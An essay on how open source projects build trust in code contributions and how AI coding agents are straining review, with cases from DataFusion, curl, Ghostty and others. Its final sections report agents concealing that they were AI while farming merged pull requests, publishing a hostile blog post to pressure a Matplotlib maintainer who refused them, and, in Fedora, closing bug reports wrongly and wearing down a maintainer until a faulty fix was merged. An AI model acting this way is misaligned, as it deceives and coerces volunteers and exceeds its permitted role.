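# How AI agents that review and merge code change trust in open source projects

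## How do open source projects decide which changes to accept?

Anyone may read, use, change and share the source code of open source software. Volunteers write much of it, and thousands of larger projects can depend on a small one. For example, Cobra is a library for building command-line programs. Its creator explains in *The Maintainer's Dilemma* that Cobra interprets the commands people type into the control tool for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, so a careless change to Cobra could break that tool. At the time, Cobra had 118 proposed changes waiting, and its creator hadn't meaningfully reviewed one in months.

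A project's maintainers have the authority to accept or refuse changes. They often deal with contributors they have never met, so they need some basis for trusting the code. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, sort that basis into identity, reputation and process, meaning roughly who someone is, how their earlier work turned out, and what tests and reviews the change has to pass. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and act on a project over many steps with little or no human direction, now propose changes, comment on other people's changes, approve them, and sometimes make it possible for them to be merged. How much this matters depends on what maintainers relied on before the agents arrived.

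### A stranger's change arrives

Suppose a stranger finds a bug in a project on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. She creates a fork, a copy of the project's repository (its files and their history) in her own account. She fixes the bug there and opens a pull request, a proposal to add her change to the original, with a page where people can discuss it. For the Linux kernel, she would instead email a patch to a mailing list. Submitting a pull request or a patch does not change the project's own code.

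Many projects want an early legal assurance that they can distribute a contributor's code. In a contributor licence agreement, the contributor grants the project the rights it needs to do so. The Kubernetes documentation team requires a signed agreement before a first pull request, according to its *Roles and responsibilities*. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that houses hundreds of projects, keeps one on file for everyone who can write to its repositories.

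*Submitting patches*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires authors to end the description of a patch with a "Signed-off-by" line giving their name and address. By adding this line, they certify the Developer's Certificate of Origin, which states that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence, and that they accept a permanent public record of the contribution. Maintainers who pass the patch along add their own lines, so the finished change lists the people who handled it. The Linux Foundation requires a proper sign-off before code can be merged into the main kernel. The sign-off identifies who vouches for the right to submit the code, but it is not evidence that the code works.

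The first evidence about the code itself usually comes from an automated job. Maintainers can set up a workflow trigger, which starts the job when an event occurs, such as the opening of a pull request. The job typically builds the software with the change included and runs the project's tests. The results take little effort to get, but they cover only what somebody thought to test.

Running a stranger's code is itself a risk, though. In 2021 people were opening pull requests just to mine cryptocurrency on the machines that run these jobs. GitHub (2021) responded by holding back jobs from first-time contributors until someone with write access to the repository clicked "Approve and run". Clicking it allowed jobs to run only on the current version of the change and did not decide whether the project should accept that change. Projects can now configure this requirement, as GitHub's *Approving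 workflow runs from forks* explains.

A second safeguard limits each job's access to the repository. Each job gets a token, a credential that expires when the job ends, and the token's permissions determine whether the job can only read the repository or also write to it. Jobs from forks got read-only tokens, and GitHub (2021) added a setting that let projects restrict the permissions of all their other jobs to the minimum. New repositories now get read-only tokens by default. Even so, GitHub reported that a significant number of workflows had full write access they didn't need. Such access is a form of standing trust, because the job can change the repository whenever its trigger fires, whether or not a maintainer is watching.

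### Commenting, approving and merging

Then a person reads the change. GitHub's review form lets the reviewer comment without taking a side, approve the change as ready to merge, or request changes when there are problems the author should fix first. Anyone who can read the repository can submit a review, and almost anyone can read a public one. A stranger can therefore approve another stranger's pull request, but that approval does not by itself decide whether the change is merged.

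An approval is binding only if a rule requires it. Maintainers can protect a branch (a line of development, such as the main version of the code) and require a set number of approvals before anyone merges into it. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, these approvals must come from people with write permission or from a designated code owner. Code owners are the people a project lists in a file as responsible for particular parts of its code. GitHub can automatically ask them for a review when a pull request changes their part, and a project can block the merge until they approve. Maintainers can also require tests to pass before a merge.

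Requiring approvals does not guarantee that a reviewer has approved all the code a project merges. By default, administrators are exempt, and an author can add new code after a reviewer's approval without losing it. Projects can turn on one setting that cancels approvals when the approved change is altered, and another that requires approval from someone other than the last person to push changes.

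Merging makes a change part of the project. Someone other than the reviewer can merge it, or the merge can be automatic. On GitHub, for example, a maintainer can set a pull request to merge by itself once it meets every requirement. The last required approval then in effect merges the change, even if the reviewer didn't intend that.

Kubernetes explicitly separates review, approval and merging. Under the procedure in its *OWNERS Files*, software first suggests at least two reviewers, using files that list who is responsible for each directory. Reviewers check code quality and correctness, and type /lgtm ("looks good to me") if they are satisfied. Any member of the Kubernetes organisation except the change's author may use this command. An approver listed for that part of the code then considers whether the change fits with other features and with older and newer versions of the software,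 and types /approve to accept it. Finally, a bot called Tide checks that the change has the labels from both commands and that nobody has placed a hold, reruns any required tests, and merges the change automatically.

Even in Kubernetes, one person can review and approve a change with a single command, because the software also counts an approver's /lgtm as /approve. Kubernetes discourages this because it undermines the aim of having two people look at each change.

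Reviewers on the Linux kernel's mailing lists record their judgments as lines in the patch. An Acked-by line means that someone, often the maintainer of the affected code, has at least looked over the patch and accepts it. In a Reviewed-by line, a named reviewer states that the patch is fit to include. Neither line merges the patch. Maintainers of the kernel's subsystems collect patches in their own copies of the code, and Linus Torvalds, who started the kernel, makes the final decision. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, most of each cycle's changes enter the main kernel during a window of about two weeks, at a rate approaching 1,000 a day. Torvalds can't be reading them all closely, so he has to rely on the subsystem maintainers' judgment for most of them.

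### Publishing a release

Most users get the change only when someone publishes a release, and projects differ a lot in how hard they make it to publish one. At the Apache Software Foundation, each project's management committee must vote on every formal release. Slides from ApacheCon, the foundation's conference, give the threshold as three binding votes in favour and more votes for than against. One project's guidelines in the foundation's *Management and Voting* add that a committee member who votes on a release is stating that they have personally done the checks, and that anyone who hasn't should not vote in favour.

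In a small project, one maintainer may build and upload the release alone, without anyone else checking that the published package matches the code that reviewers saw.

### What reputation buys

What contributors can do in a project depends on their record. They gain the first privilege early, since GitHub's 2021 hold on automated jobs applied only to first-time contributors. Later privileges take longer to earn. In the Kubernetes documentation project, someone with at least five substantial pull requests can apply for membership if two reviewers or approvers sponsor them. Contributors can treat a member's review as advice but must address a reviewer's feedback, and only approvers and the team's leads can merge changes. Universal Blue, which builds on Fedora Linux, asks would-be approvers for at least three months of membership, five pull requests on which they were the primary reviewer,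 and twenty substantial ones they reviewed or merged.

According to the Apache Software Foundation's *The ASF contributor ladder*, a project's management committee invites people to become committers, who can change the code directly. The criteria vary greatly between projects, and so does what a committer may do alone. Some projects follow "review then commit". Others allow "commit then review", where a trusted person's change goes in first and colleagues review it afterwards.

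Contributors can also lose their reviewer or approver roles if they become inactive. Kubernetes counts people as inactive if they make fewer than ten recorded contributions in a year. It removes inactive reviewers from its lists and moves inactive approvers to an emeritus section, where they can no longer approve code.

All of this measures competence and persistence. It measures intentions only indirectly, on the assumption that hardly anyone would spend years helping a project in order to harm it.

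### The xz backdoor

Somebody attacked XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include, by first gaining its maintainer's trust. Lasse Collin had long maintained the project as an unpaid hobby. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), an account named Jia Tan sent a harmless patch in October 2021 and kept sending good ones. In spring 2022, two other accounts began complaining about the slow pace. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," one of them wrote, though Collin had already accepted several of Tan's patches. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Tan might take on a bigger role. The complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else online. The accounts were probably sock puppets, false accounts that make one party look like several independent people.

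By the end of 2022 Tan was merging changes directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a first release. The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. In February 2024 Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in. Part of it was only in the published release package, so even a careful reader of the repository would have missed that part. The release had reached development versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, when the developer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor. He warned the public on 29 March 2024, and Debian went back to an older version.

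Tan's early patches to xz appear to have been fine, so it's hard to fault their review. The problem arose when one person came to approve, merge and publish changes with nobody checking. The Apache Software Foundation says it worries about communities that centre on a few people "working virtually without review", and xz was already such a project before Tan arrived. Still, the attacker needed more than two years of real work to win the trust of this one project.

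### Bots before AI agents

Open source projects used bots to create and manage pull requests long before AI agents existed. Dependency updaters such as Dependabot open a pull request when a library that a project uses has a new version, often changing little more than a version number. The Kubernetes bots assign reviewers, apply labels, merge changes, and close pull requests that nobody has touched for 90 days.

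Maintainers never had to wonder about an ordinary bot's intentions or taste, because it followed a fixed rule and a person could check its output quickly. Tide merges code only after people have given the commands that allow it, so the decision stays with them. Gao and colleagues kept ordinary bots in a separate category when they looked for signs of AI in pull requests. That seems right, because a dependency updater doesn't decide what a project needs or argue for its change when a reviewer objects.

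### Effort as a filter

Maintainers could also judge a human stranger with no record by the work visible in the pull request. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes this from inside Apache DataFusion, a database query engine, where a newcomer had to learn the software, the programming language Rust and the project's procedures before they could contribute. Lamb took that effort as evidence of commitment and felt that the project owed the newcomer a review in return. *The Maintainer's Dilemma* quotes a similar idea from Bryan Cantrill of the computer company Oxide, who wrote that readers ordinarily presume the writer has done more of the intellectual work than they have themselves.

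The effort of writing a change discouraged people from submitting junk. A plausible change might take an evening to write even if it was wrong, while a maintainer could close a hopeless one in a minute, so few people bothered. This didn't deter the cryptocurrency miners of 2021, because they only needed their code to run and didn't have to persuade anyone to accept it.

Reviewing a change properly has always taken a lot of work. *The Maintainer's Dilemma* argues that evaluating and merging a change is far harder than writing new code, because much of what a reviewer needs to know is in the maintainers' heads. The effort of writing changes used to limit how many needed such a review, but a short prompt to a coding agent can now produce a pull request that looks like an evening's work. Gao and colleagues write that when the work of producing a contribution falls faster than the work of checking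 it, the maintainer still has to establish that the change is correct, safe and maintainable, and that someone will answer for it. By late 2026, Lamb had concluded that most new pull requests to DataFusion came from people who had not put substantial effort into the project.

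## Why are projects restricting who may contribute?

DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, according to Lamb. The number of accounts opening their first pull request in the project each month more than tripled between June and October. One newcomer's account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. That many would once have taken a couple of weeks of evenings to write, and the work would have given the newcomer a strong claim on a reviewer's time.

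Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories over 30 days, and some sent more than 500 pull requests. It's unlikely that anyone paid much attention to that many changes. Lamb thinks most of the people behind these accounts mean well, since a prompt like "find and fix bugs in open source projects" isn't obviously malicious.

Much of the code was correct in a narrow sense, but Lamb complains that it often solved the wrong problem, solved a problem nobody had, or patched a symptom without fixing the cause (faults Lamb also finds in plenty of human code). For example, several contributors sent patches to help DataFusion handle particular kinds of subquery, a query nested inside a larger one. Each patch added a special case and introduced bugs that made the database return wrong results. The maintainers stopped the patches and began work on a general design.

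Code review discussions got worse too. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb describes writing review comments and getting what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes. A contributor who only relayed the comments to an AI tool added work but no value, because Lamb could have prompted the tool directly.

### What DataFusion changed

DataFusion now limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests, not counting drafts. Under its AI policy, agents should open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close those without it more quickly. They also use a script to find unusually prolific authors who probably put little effort into each change. If such an author leaves review comments unanswered or replies with raw agent output, the maintainers close the pull request.

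The project also moved its automated tests for outside contributions to the contributor's own fork, where they use the contributor's allowance of machine time. On some days in the autumn, jobs that used to start within a minute or two had taken more than seven hours to start. The wait is now back to minutes.

Moving the tests has been the clearest success so far. It worked because it returned the burden of testing to the person proposing the change. Nobody has found an equivalent for review, and the number of open pull requests was still climbing when Lamb wrote about these changes on 1 December 2026. Lamb now uses GitHub's "Request changes" button far more freely, which improves the code. One change shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 before it was ready to merge, but somebody who understood the system had to keep reading the new versions.

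### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Many maintainers call low-quality AI contributions "AI slop". For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had described as slop. Some maintainers rename a pull request they consider slop, so the researchers searched titles for "slop", "ai junk" and "ai spam". They also searched for labels such as "slop" and "rejected ai". They found 1,959 pull requests. One researcher checked these by hand and discarded 173 false matches, leaving 1,786.

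The oldest of these pull requests dates from July 2024, and for about a year contributors opened no more than a handful a month. The monthly number then rose to 50 in October 2025, 62 in January 2026 and a peak of 342 in May. It was 327 in June and 335 in July, the last two months in the study.

Maintainers merged 11 (0.6%) of the 1,786 flagged pull requests and closed half of the rest within about six hours. Raskin and colleagues compare this merge rate with about 85% in a study from before AI coding tools. Comparing sizes is more informative than comparing merge rates, because a maintainer who labels a pull request slop has usually already decided against it. The median flagged pull request had one commit (a saved set of changes) and touched two files, the same as in the older study. A typical one therefore looks like any other small contribution at a glance, and the maintainer has to open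 it to find out what it is.

Only 13.9% of the authors disclosed at the start that they had used AI, and another 1.6% said so after a maintainer asked. Contributors who disclosed AI use and did a good job wouldn't be in the sample, so these figures don't give a disclosure rate for AI-assisted work in general. Two thirds of the pull requests linked to an issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests, so most authors had at least used their tools on something the project had on record. The author protested in just 4.1% of cases.

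Maintainers gave no reason for their decisions on 439 pull requests, about a quarter of those Raskin and colleagues examined. This "unspecified" category was the largest, but it was not the majority they claim. The most common stated reasons were a breach of the project's AI policy (141), changes that made no sense to the maintainers (122), and work that looked AI-generated (117). Maintainers cited a failed build for only 42. This fits what Lamb saw at DataFusion, where reviewers could tell little from passing tests about whether a change was worth having.

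The sample has serious limits. Transformers, a library for working with AI models, supplied 454 of its pull requests, and Click, a Python library for command-line programs, supplied 291. Together they account for about 42% of the sample and 339 of the 439 decisions without a stated reason. Some of the flagged work may have come from inexperienced people who used no AI, and some of the growth may reflect wider use of the word "slop".

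The researchers found flagged pull requests in only 76 of the 10,000 repositories, and they suggest the problem may be less severe across open source than it feels to the maintainers it affects. Even that conclusion is hard to draw from this method, because a project that quietly closes bad pull requests doesn't appear in the data. DataFusion's troubles peaked after the study ended, and its label for suspect contributors, "Prolific Author", contains none of the words the researchers searched for. They treat their count as a lower bound, which seems right.

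*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an analysis by Afroz and colleagues that doesn't depend on labels. They compared what happened to pull requests in 294 repositories with an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. The merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% below the estimate. This can't show which changes came from AI, but it suggests that occasional contributors are having a harder time than before.

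### curl's security reports

curl is a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. It met the same problem first in reports of security flaws, for which it paid. From April 2019 its bug bounty rewarded people who reported real vulnerabilities through the platform HackerOne. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, ended it on 31 January 2026.

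In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) says the share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. His later slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe a bad report that cited a nonexistent function, a crash that did not happen and an invented debugging session. Such reports could take a long time to debunk, and Stenberg described a serious toll on the team's mental health. He also blamed a decline in reports that weren't obviously AI-written, and reporters who preferred arguing about a flaw to helping fix it.

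Stenberg suspected that the money attracted many of these reports. But other open source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Node, had seen no meaningful increase in reports, and he acknowledged that he didn't know why curl had it worse. People suggested charging a small fee for each report instead. He declined because handling international payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would discourage some people who had found real flaws.

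The reports then got better. curl returned to HackerOne in March, and Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. By October, according to his *ignore the slop* (2026), all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. They were typically accurate but far too long. Ending the rewards may have driven off the people sending junk, but AI tools were improving over the same months, so it's hard to say how much ending them achieved.

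The workload did not fall when the reports improved. In a May post quoted on Simon Willison's link blog, *26th May 2026*, Stenberg said curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. For several days in October, it received about ten a day. According to his slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, and higher-quality reports take longer.

Some of this work has been very valuable. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 vulnerabilities that curl has since published, more than any other group or individual has found, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). A batch from Anthropic's scanning service for open source projects was less impressive. It listed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.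 Three weren't bugs, and the last was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 pointed at something real, but the AI was poor at judging how much it mattered. (curl had also raised its own bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.)

Maintainers can close a weak pull request and lose very little, but they can't dismiss a report of a real vulnerability, because their users stay exposed whoever found it. Since 26 October, curl has tried to spread the work of handling these reports by asking people to file those of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. Stenberg accepted that risk because the key maintainers were close to the limit of what they could manage.

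curl has also had trouble with pull requests, and has cut the number that any contributor may have open to two, whether or not they use AI. In his *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, Stenberg described a steep rise in AI-aided pull requests of uneven quality, and he suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their agents had written. In January he had thought the project was safe from bad pull requests, because nobody needed to look at a change until it had passed about 200 automated jobs.

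### A maintainer who welcomes AI contributions

Miguel de Icaza has had a better experience with AI contributions. He maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal emulators (the windows in which people type commands). In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he gets involve AI. The early AI code he saw, mostly in other people's forks, was bad. It patched over symptoms and showed no understanding of the system. In one fork, somebody had run an agent on every open issue but never submitted the results.

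He says the fixes have gone from wrong to roughly right over the past year. People who would once have sent him a bug report now send a detailed pull request. Even when the code needs more work, he values it as proof that a real user ran into a real problem. He has AI tools review each change before he reads it closely, then coaches the contributor or finishes the work himself. Occasionally someone still pastes his comments into a chatbot and pastes back the output, and he understands why this enrages maintainers.

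This is hard to reconcile with DataFusion's many fixes for problems nobody had, unless the two projects attract different kinds of contributors. De Icaza believes that his contributors are users who hit the bug themselves, while many of DataFusion's newcomers seem to have been working through one repository after another. Lamb now reviews pull requests from actual users first, and so would probably agree that this difference matters. De Icaza's evidence is also limited to one maintainer's rough estimate for one library, and he admits that his style of review would be hard to scale up where a few people are already overworked.

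### What the restrictions filter on

Most of the new restrictions replace effort with another sign that a contribution deserves attention. The simplest sign is an existing relationship with the project. GitHub lets maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators (people who already have access to the repository). Either setting keeps out unsupervised agents, but it also keeps out capable people who are new to the project.

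curl and DataFusion adopted limits based on quantity, and GitHub introduced a general version in June 2026. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) explains that maintainers choose how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Someone who reaches the limit has to close one or get one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them any other powers. Pull requests opened by a person's AI agent count towards that person's limit. In August, GitHub began letting organisations set one limit for all their repositories, according to *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

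GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that a limit makes contributors decide which of their changes matter most before a maintainer has to. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, says there that the limit has made his team want to review pull requests again. The page also reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests across GitHub in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. These figures count only merged changes, so much of the growth is in work that somebody wanted.

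The whiteboard software project tldraw went further. In January 2026 its founder, Steve Ruiz, announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders, while leaving bug reports and discussions open. According to *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*, Ruiz had used an AI tool to turn his rough notes into GitHub issues, and he noticed that outsiders were feeding those issues to their own AI tools and sending back plausible code for tasks he had never thought through. In tldraw's *Stay away from my trash*, Ruiz asks why he would want someone else to write the code if that is now the easy part. He still wants context from outsiders, such as what they were trying to do and what got in their way, which they can provide without writing code.

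Ghostty, a terminal emulator, requires someone in the project to vouch for each new contributor. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, uses AI heavily himself. According to the same survey of policies, Ghostty first asked contributors to disclose AI use, in August 2025. By January 2026 the number of bad pull requests had risen about tenfold, and Ghostty began to refuse AI-written pull requests that weren't tied to an issue it had accepted. It added the vouching rule in February. First-time contributors must now introduce themselves in a discussion, in their own words, and software closes their pull requests if nobody has vouched for them. Repeat offenders go on a public denouncement list that other projects can consult. A newcomer could have a chatbot write the introduction, but would risk being put on that list.

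AutoGPT takes nearly the opposite approach and welcomes pull requests from agents, which write a large share of those it receives. "It's basically somebody else paying for your compute," Tindle says in GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*. He uses the contributor licence agreement to check that a human is involved. Signing it requires opening a browser and logging in through GitHub on a separate site, which agents are bad at, partly because few people want to give an agent that much access to their account. If nobody has signed after a week, the project closes the pull request and invites the author to sign and reopen it.

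A signature shows that a person was there for a few minutes, not that they read the code, so AutoGPT relies on other checks for quality. It requires a certain level of test coverage, and its pull request template asks for a test plan, worded so that an agent filling it in will start the software and try out the change. Tindle says the project now almost never gets pull requests that don't work, and instead gets working ones that don't fit its plans. That's an improvement, but someone who knows the plans still has to turn them down.

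### Newcomers and mentoring

Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which casual contributors were almost half of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.73% of the commits. A project that shuts them out therefore loses little code in the short run. But it may lose people who would have stayed, since most of today's maintainers began as strangers with a small fix.

Lamb used to put new contributors first, partly as an investment in the community. Lamb now favours actual users, people who have contributed before, changes that other contributors have already approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history elsewhere. Lamb concedes that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem for anyone trying to build a record, but trusts motivated people to find a way. Ruiz found one after the maintainers of the drawing tool Excalidraw closed one of his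 first big open source contributions because they wanted him to open an issue first. He cared enough about the feature to see it through. But in another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, about 30% of surveyed contributors whose pull requests had failed said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again.

Maintainers also lose human contact. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among fifteen maintainers at EuroPython, a large Python conference. The organisers expected to hear about time spent on review, but the maintainers kept returning to this loss. Many of them had enjoyed helping someone get a first fix merged, and that had helped keep them going. When an agent is answering, there may be nobody to teach. One maintainer remarked that a contribution looked AI-written, and the contributor replied that they had written it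 themselves the night before. Fifteen people at one conference can't show how common this is. But "looks AI-generated" was also among the most common reasons in the slop study, and rejecting contributions on those grounds will sometimes turn away a beginner who did all the work.

The main reply to these worries is that maintainers already had no time to spare. Raskin and colleagues note that the growing number of open pull requests was straining them before generative AI. A maintainer named Brooks, quoted by LeadDev, doubts that many projects were ever well placed to handle everything people sent them. Lamb adds that the existing system was already unfair, because the stream of new pull requests often left longtime contributors waiting weeks for a review and slowed large projects that users needed. On this view, restrictions preserve some mentoring by leaving maintainers time for the people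 who are likely to stay. Lamb also argues that beginners can now learn programming faster from an AI tool than from an overworked volunteer. That's probably true of programming, but much less so of a project's history and taste, which future maintainers have to learn from current ones.

I think this reply justifies having some restriction, but it doesn't help much in choosing one. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review and found that AI authorship alone didn't lead them to reject a change. When a newcomer submitted AI-written code, respondents cared more about how the newcomer took part in the review than about the reputation on their profile. Judging newcomers by their participation seems fairer, but it takes longer, because a maintainer has to begin the review before there is any participation to judge, while checking the age of an account takes seconds.

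Restrictions can turn away experts too. De Icaza sent the game engine Godot a small fix that his team had tested in its own product, and disclosed that he had used AI. Godot's maintainers rejected it under their AI rules. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements, and he says teams like his will keep useful patches in their own copies, which AI has made easy to maintain.

### Volume and trust

Limits on how many pull requests a person may open are meant to reduce volume, and they don't directly address trust. If a stranger may open only two, the maintainer still knows no more about that person and doesn't know whether anyone understands the code.

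The slop study suggests that limits may not reduce volume much either. The 291 flagged pull requests at Click came from 256 different accounts, so allowing each account only one pull request ever would have stopped just 35 of them. At Transformers, where 298 accounts opened 454, the same rule would have stopped about a third. A real limit would stop fewer, because it applies only to pull requests that are open at the same time, and maintainers closed most of these within hours. Limits should work better against the account that opened 12 in one night at DataFusion. GitHub concedes that they do not stop someone who sends a few pull requests to each of hundreds of repositories, and it is exploring controls that would work across repositories.

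Still, a limit can help a little with trust. Lamb finds that contributors who have to choose between their changes also have to explain the choice, which gives reviewers some idea of what they want and why. Stenberg wants people to get one change right before they bring the next. A contributor who does this a few times starts to build a record, and the maintainer can see how they respond to criticism.

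Even a perfect way to recognise honest and competent contributors would not solve the problem of volume either. Curl's security reports became much more trustworthy during 2026, but there were still too many for Stenberg's team to handle in the time it had. Projects need to address both problems, and the measures that deal most directly with trust, such as Ghostty's vouching, take a maintainer's time for each new contributor.

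GitHub plans to automatically exempt contributors from a limit if they have already had a pull request merged in the repository, if their account is old enough, or if they belong to a particular organisation. Maintainers have long used similar signs to judge people. But an agent can also get a small fix merged, and its account will get older whether or not a person is using it.

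## What happens when an AI agent builds or fakes a reputation?

In February 2026 a GitHub account named Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within about two weeks. An AI agent was running the account without disclosing this on GitHub, Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Maintainers merged some of its work, including changes to the build tool Nx and to ESLint Plugin Unicorn, a set of rules for checking JavaScript code.

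The agent then used these merges to look for paid work. One of its emails went to Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database and works for Socket, a company that looks for malicious code in open source packages. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the email described the sender as an autonomous AI agent with at least six merged pull requests on OpenClaw, open source software for running such agents. The agent hadn't told the maintainers reviewing its code that it was an AI.

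Maintainers read a history of merged work as a sign of competence and persistence. Kai Gritun's history was some evidence of competence, since people who knew the projects had accepted the code. But it was almost no evidence of persistence, because seven pull requests a day take an agent's operator very little effort. At most eight of the 95 repositories got more than one pull request, so no maintainer could have seen the pattern by looking at a single project, and the limits on open pull requests that GitHub introduced in June would barely have slowed the account.

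People were inflating their records before agents did. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) describes a June 2024 warning from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, about accounts that built up their standing by interacting with already closed issues and pull requests. This padding is fairly easy to spot once somebody opens the old discussions, but Kai Gritun's merges were real.

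Socket argued that agents sending pull requests in these numbers could help set up supply chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches many victims through software they all depend on. Jia Tan, the obvious comparison, earned the right to merge changes to xz by contributing good patches, but only after working on that one project for more than a year. Most privileges in open source apply only within one project, so getting a fix merged in Nx doesn't let anyone approve code in Kubernetes.

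A scattered record is more useful when a maintainer only glances at a stranger's profile. At DataFusion, Lamb prefers accounts that are more than a year old and have a reasonable history elsewhere, which he judges partly by such a glance. An account like Kai Gritun's could already show some history elsewhere, and would only have to wait until it was more than a year old.

Socket warned about how someone might later use such a record. It had seen only undisclosed automation and unsolicited email, and the maintainers who merged the changes had judged the code worth having.

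### A refusal at Matplotlib

That same month, another agent attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, one of the most popular Python charting libraries. An account named crabby-rathbun had opened a pull request there in response to an issue about a possible small speed gain. Willison (2026) writes that the code was clearly AI-generated and that Shambaugh closed the pull request. According to PC Gamer, he closed it because the issue was open only to human contributors.

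The issue was labeled "Good first issue", which projects use to set aside easy tasks for newcomers to learn on. If an agent does the task, the project gets a small improvement but loses a chance to teach someone, however good the code is.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice. It was putting pressure on the person who had refused it, not trying to build a record of its own. Volunteers may be especially vulnerable to such pressure because a good reputation is one of the few things they get from the work.

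Shambaugh published his own account. He was in a better position than xz's Lasse Collin, who had partly accepted the complaints about his slowness. Shambaugh could point to an existing restriction, and the project lost nothing important by turning down a minor optimisation.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the attack and attributed to Shambaugh several sentences he had never written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the reporters had asked a chatbot to collect quotes from his blog, which blocks AI tools, and that the chatbot made up plausible ones instead. Ars Technica later admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes. Within days, two AI systems had put false or hostile material about the same volunteer on the public web, where anyone who looks him up might find it.

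The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and said they had set it up as a social experiment, to see whether it could contribute to open source scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything it was doing. The operator didn't explain why they had left it running for six days after it published the post.

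The pull request was harmless. But leaving the agent running for six days after it publicly attacked Shambaugh was careless at best, and during that time he had no identifiable person to complain to.

### An established account in Fedora

In May 2026, an agent caused trouble in Fedora while using an existing contributor's account. On 27 May, Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality assurance team wrote to the account's owner and copied the project's developer and testing mailing lists. He began, "It's great that you're trying to fix things," but described the results as "kind of erratic", according to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), an article on the Linux news site LWN.

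Fedora packages software that other projects write, so a bug in Fedora isn't fixed until Fedora ships the repair. The agent had assigned dozens of bug reports to its account, although the owner didn't appear to maintain any of the affected packages and so couldn't fix the bugs in Fedora. It closed some reports as soon as it had proposed a fix to the original project. It dismissed others as not being bugs, sometimes with a comment that added little to what the reporter had said. In one case it confidently blamed the firmware and recommended installing a driver, which Williamson thought could cause new problems.

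The agent also sent an incorrect fix to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. When a maintainer objected, the agent replied with generated justifications. By Williamson's account, these eventually overwhelmed the maintainer, who merged the change. The developers released it in Anaconda 45.5 on 26 May and removed it in 45.6 on 2 June.

This complicates an idea that Rahman and colleagues found among reviewers, that newcomers can be judged by how they take part in a review. The idea makes sense when replying takes thought, because a contributor who answers objections patiently probably understands the code and wants to get it right. But an agent can produce a long, confident reply in seconds, and the maintainer then has to work out what is wrong with it. At Anaconda, the review worked at first, since the maintainer read the change and had doubts. It failed when the maintainer gave in because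 continuing to refuse took more effort.

Williamson found the problem by going through the account's whole history. Many of the comments looked plausible on their own, as Kai Gritun's pull requests did, but the same behaviour on dozens of reports about unrelated packages exposed the agent.

Within an hour and a half, Williamson passed on a reply from the account's owner, who said that somebody had compromised his credentials and that he wasn't behind the AI system. News coverage such as It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* describes the account as hijacked, while *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* calls the agent "allegedly rogue". If the owner is right, someone took over a trusted account; otherwise, someone let an agent run unsupervised. Either way, Williamson treated everything the account had done as suspect and asked others to help check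 it. Fedora revoked the account's group privileges.

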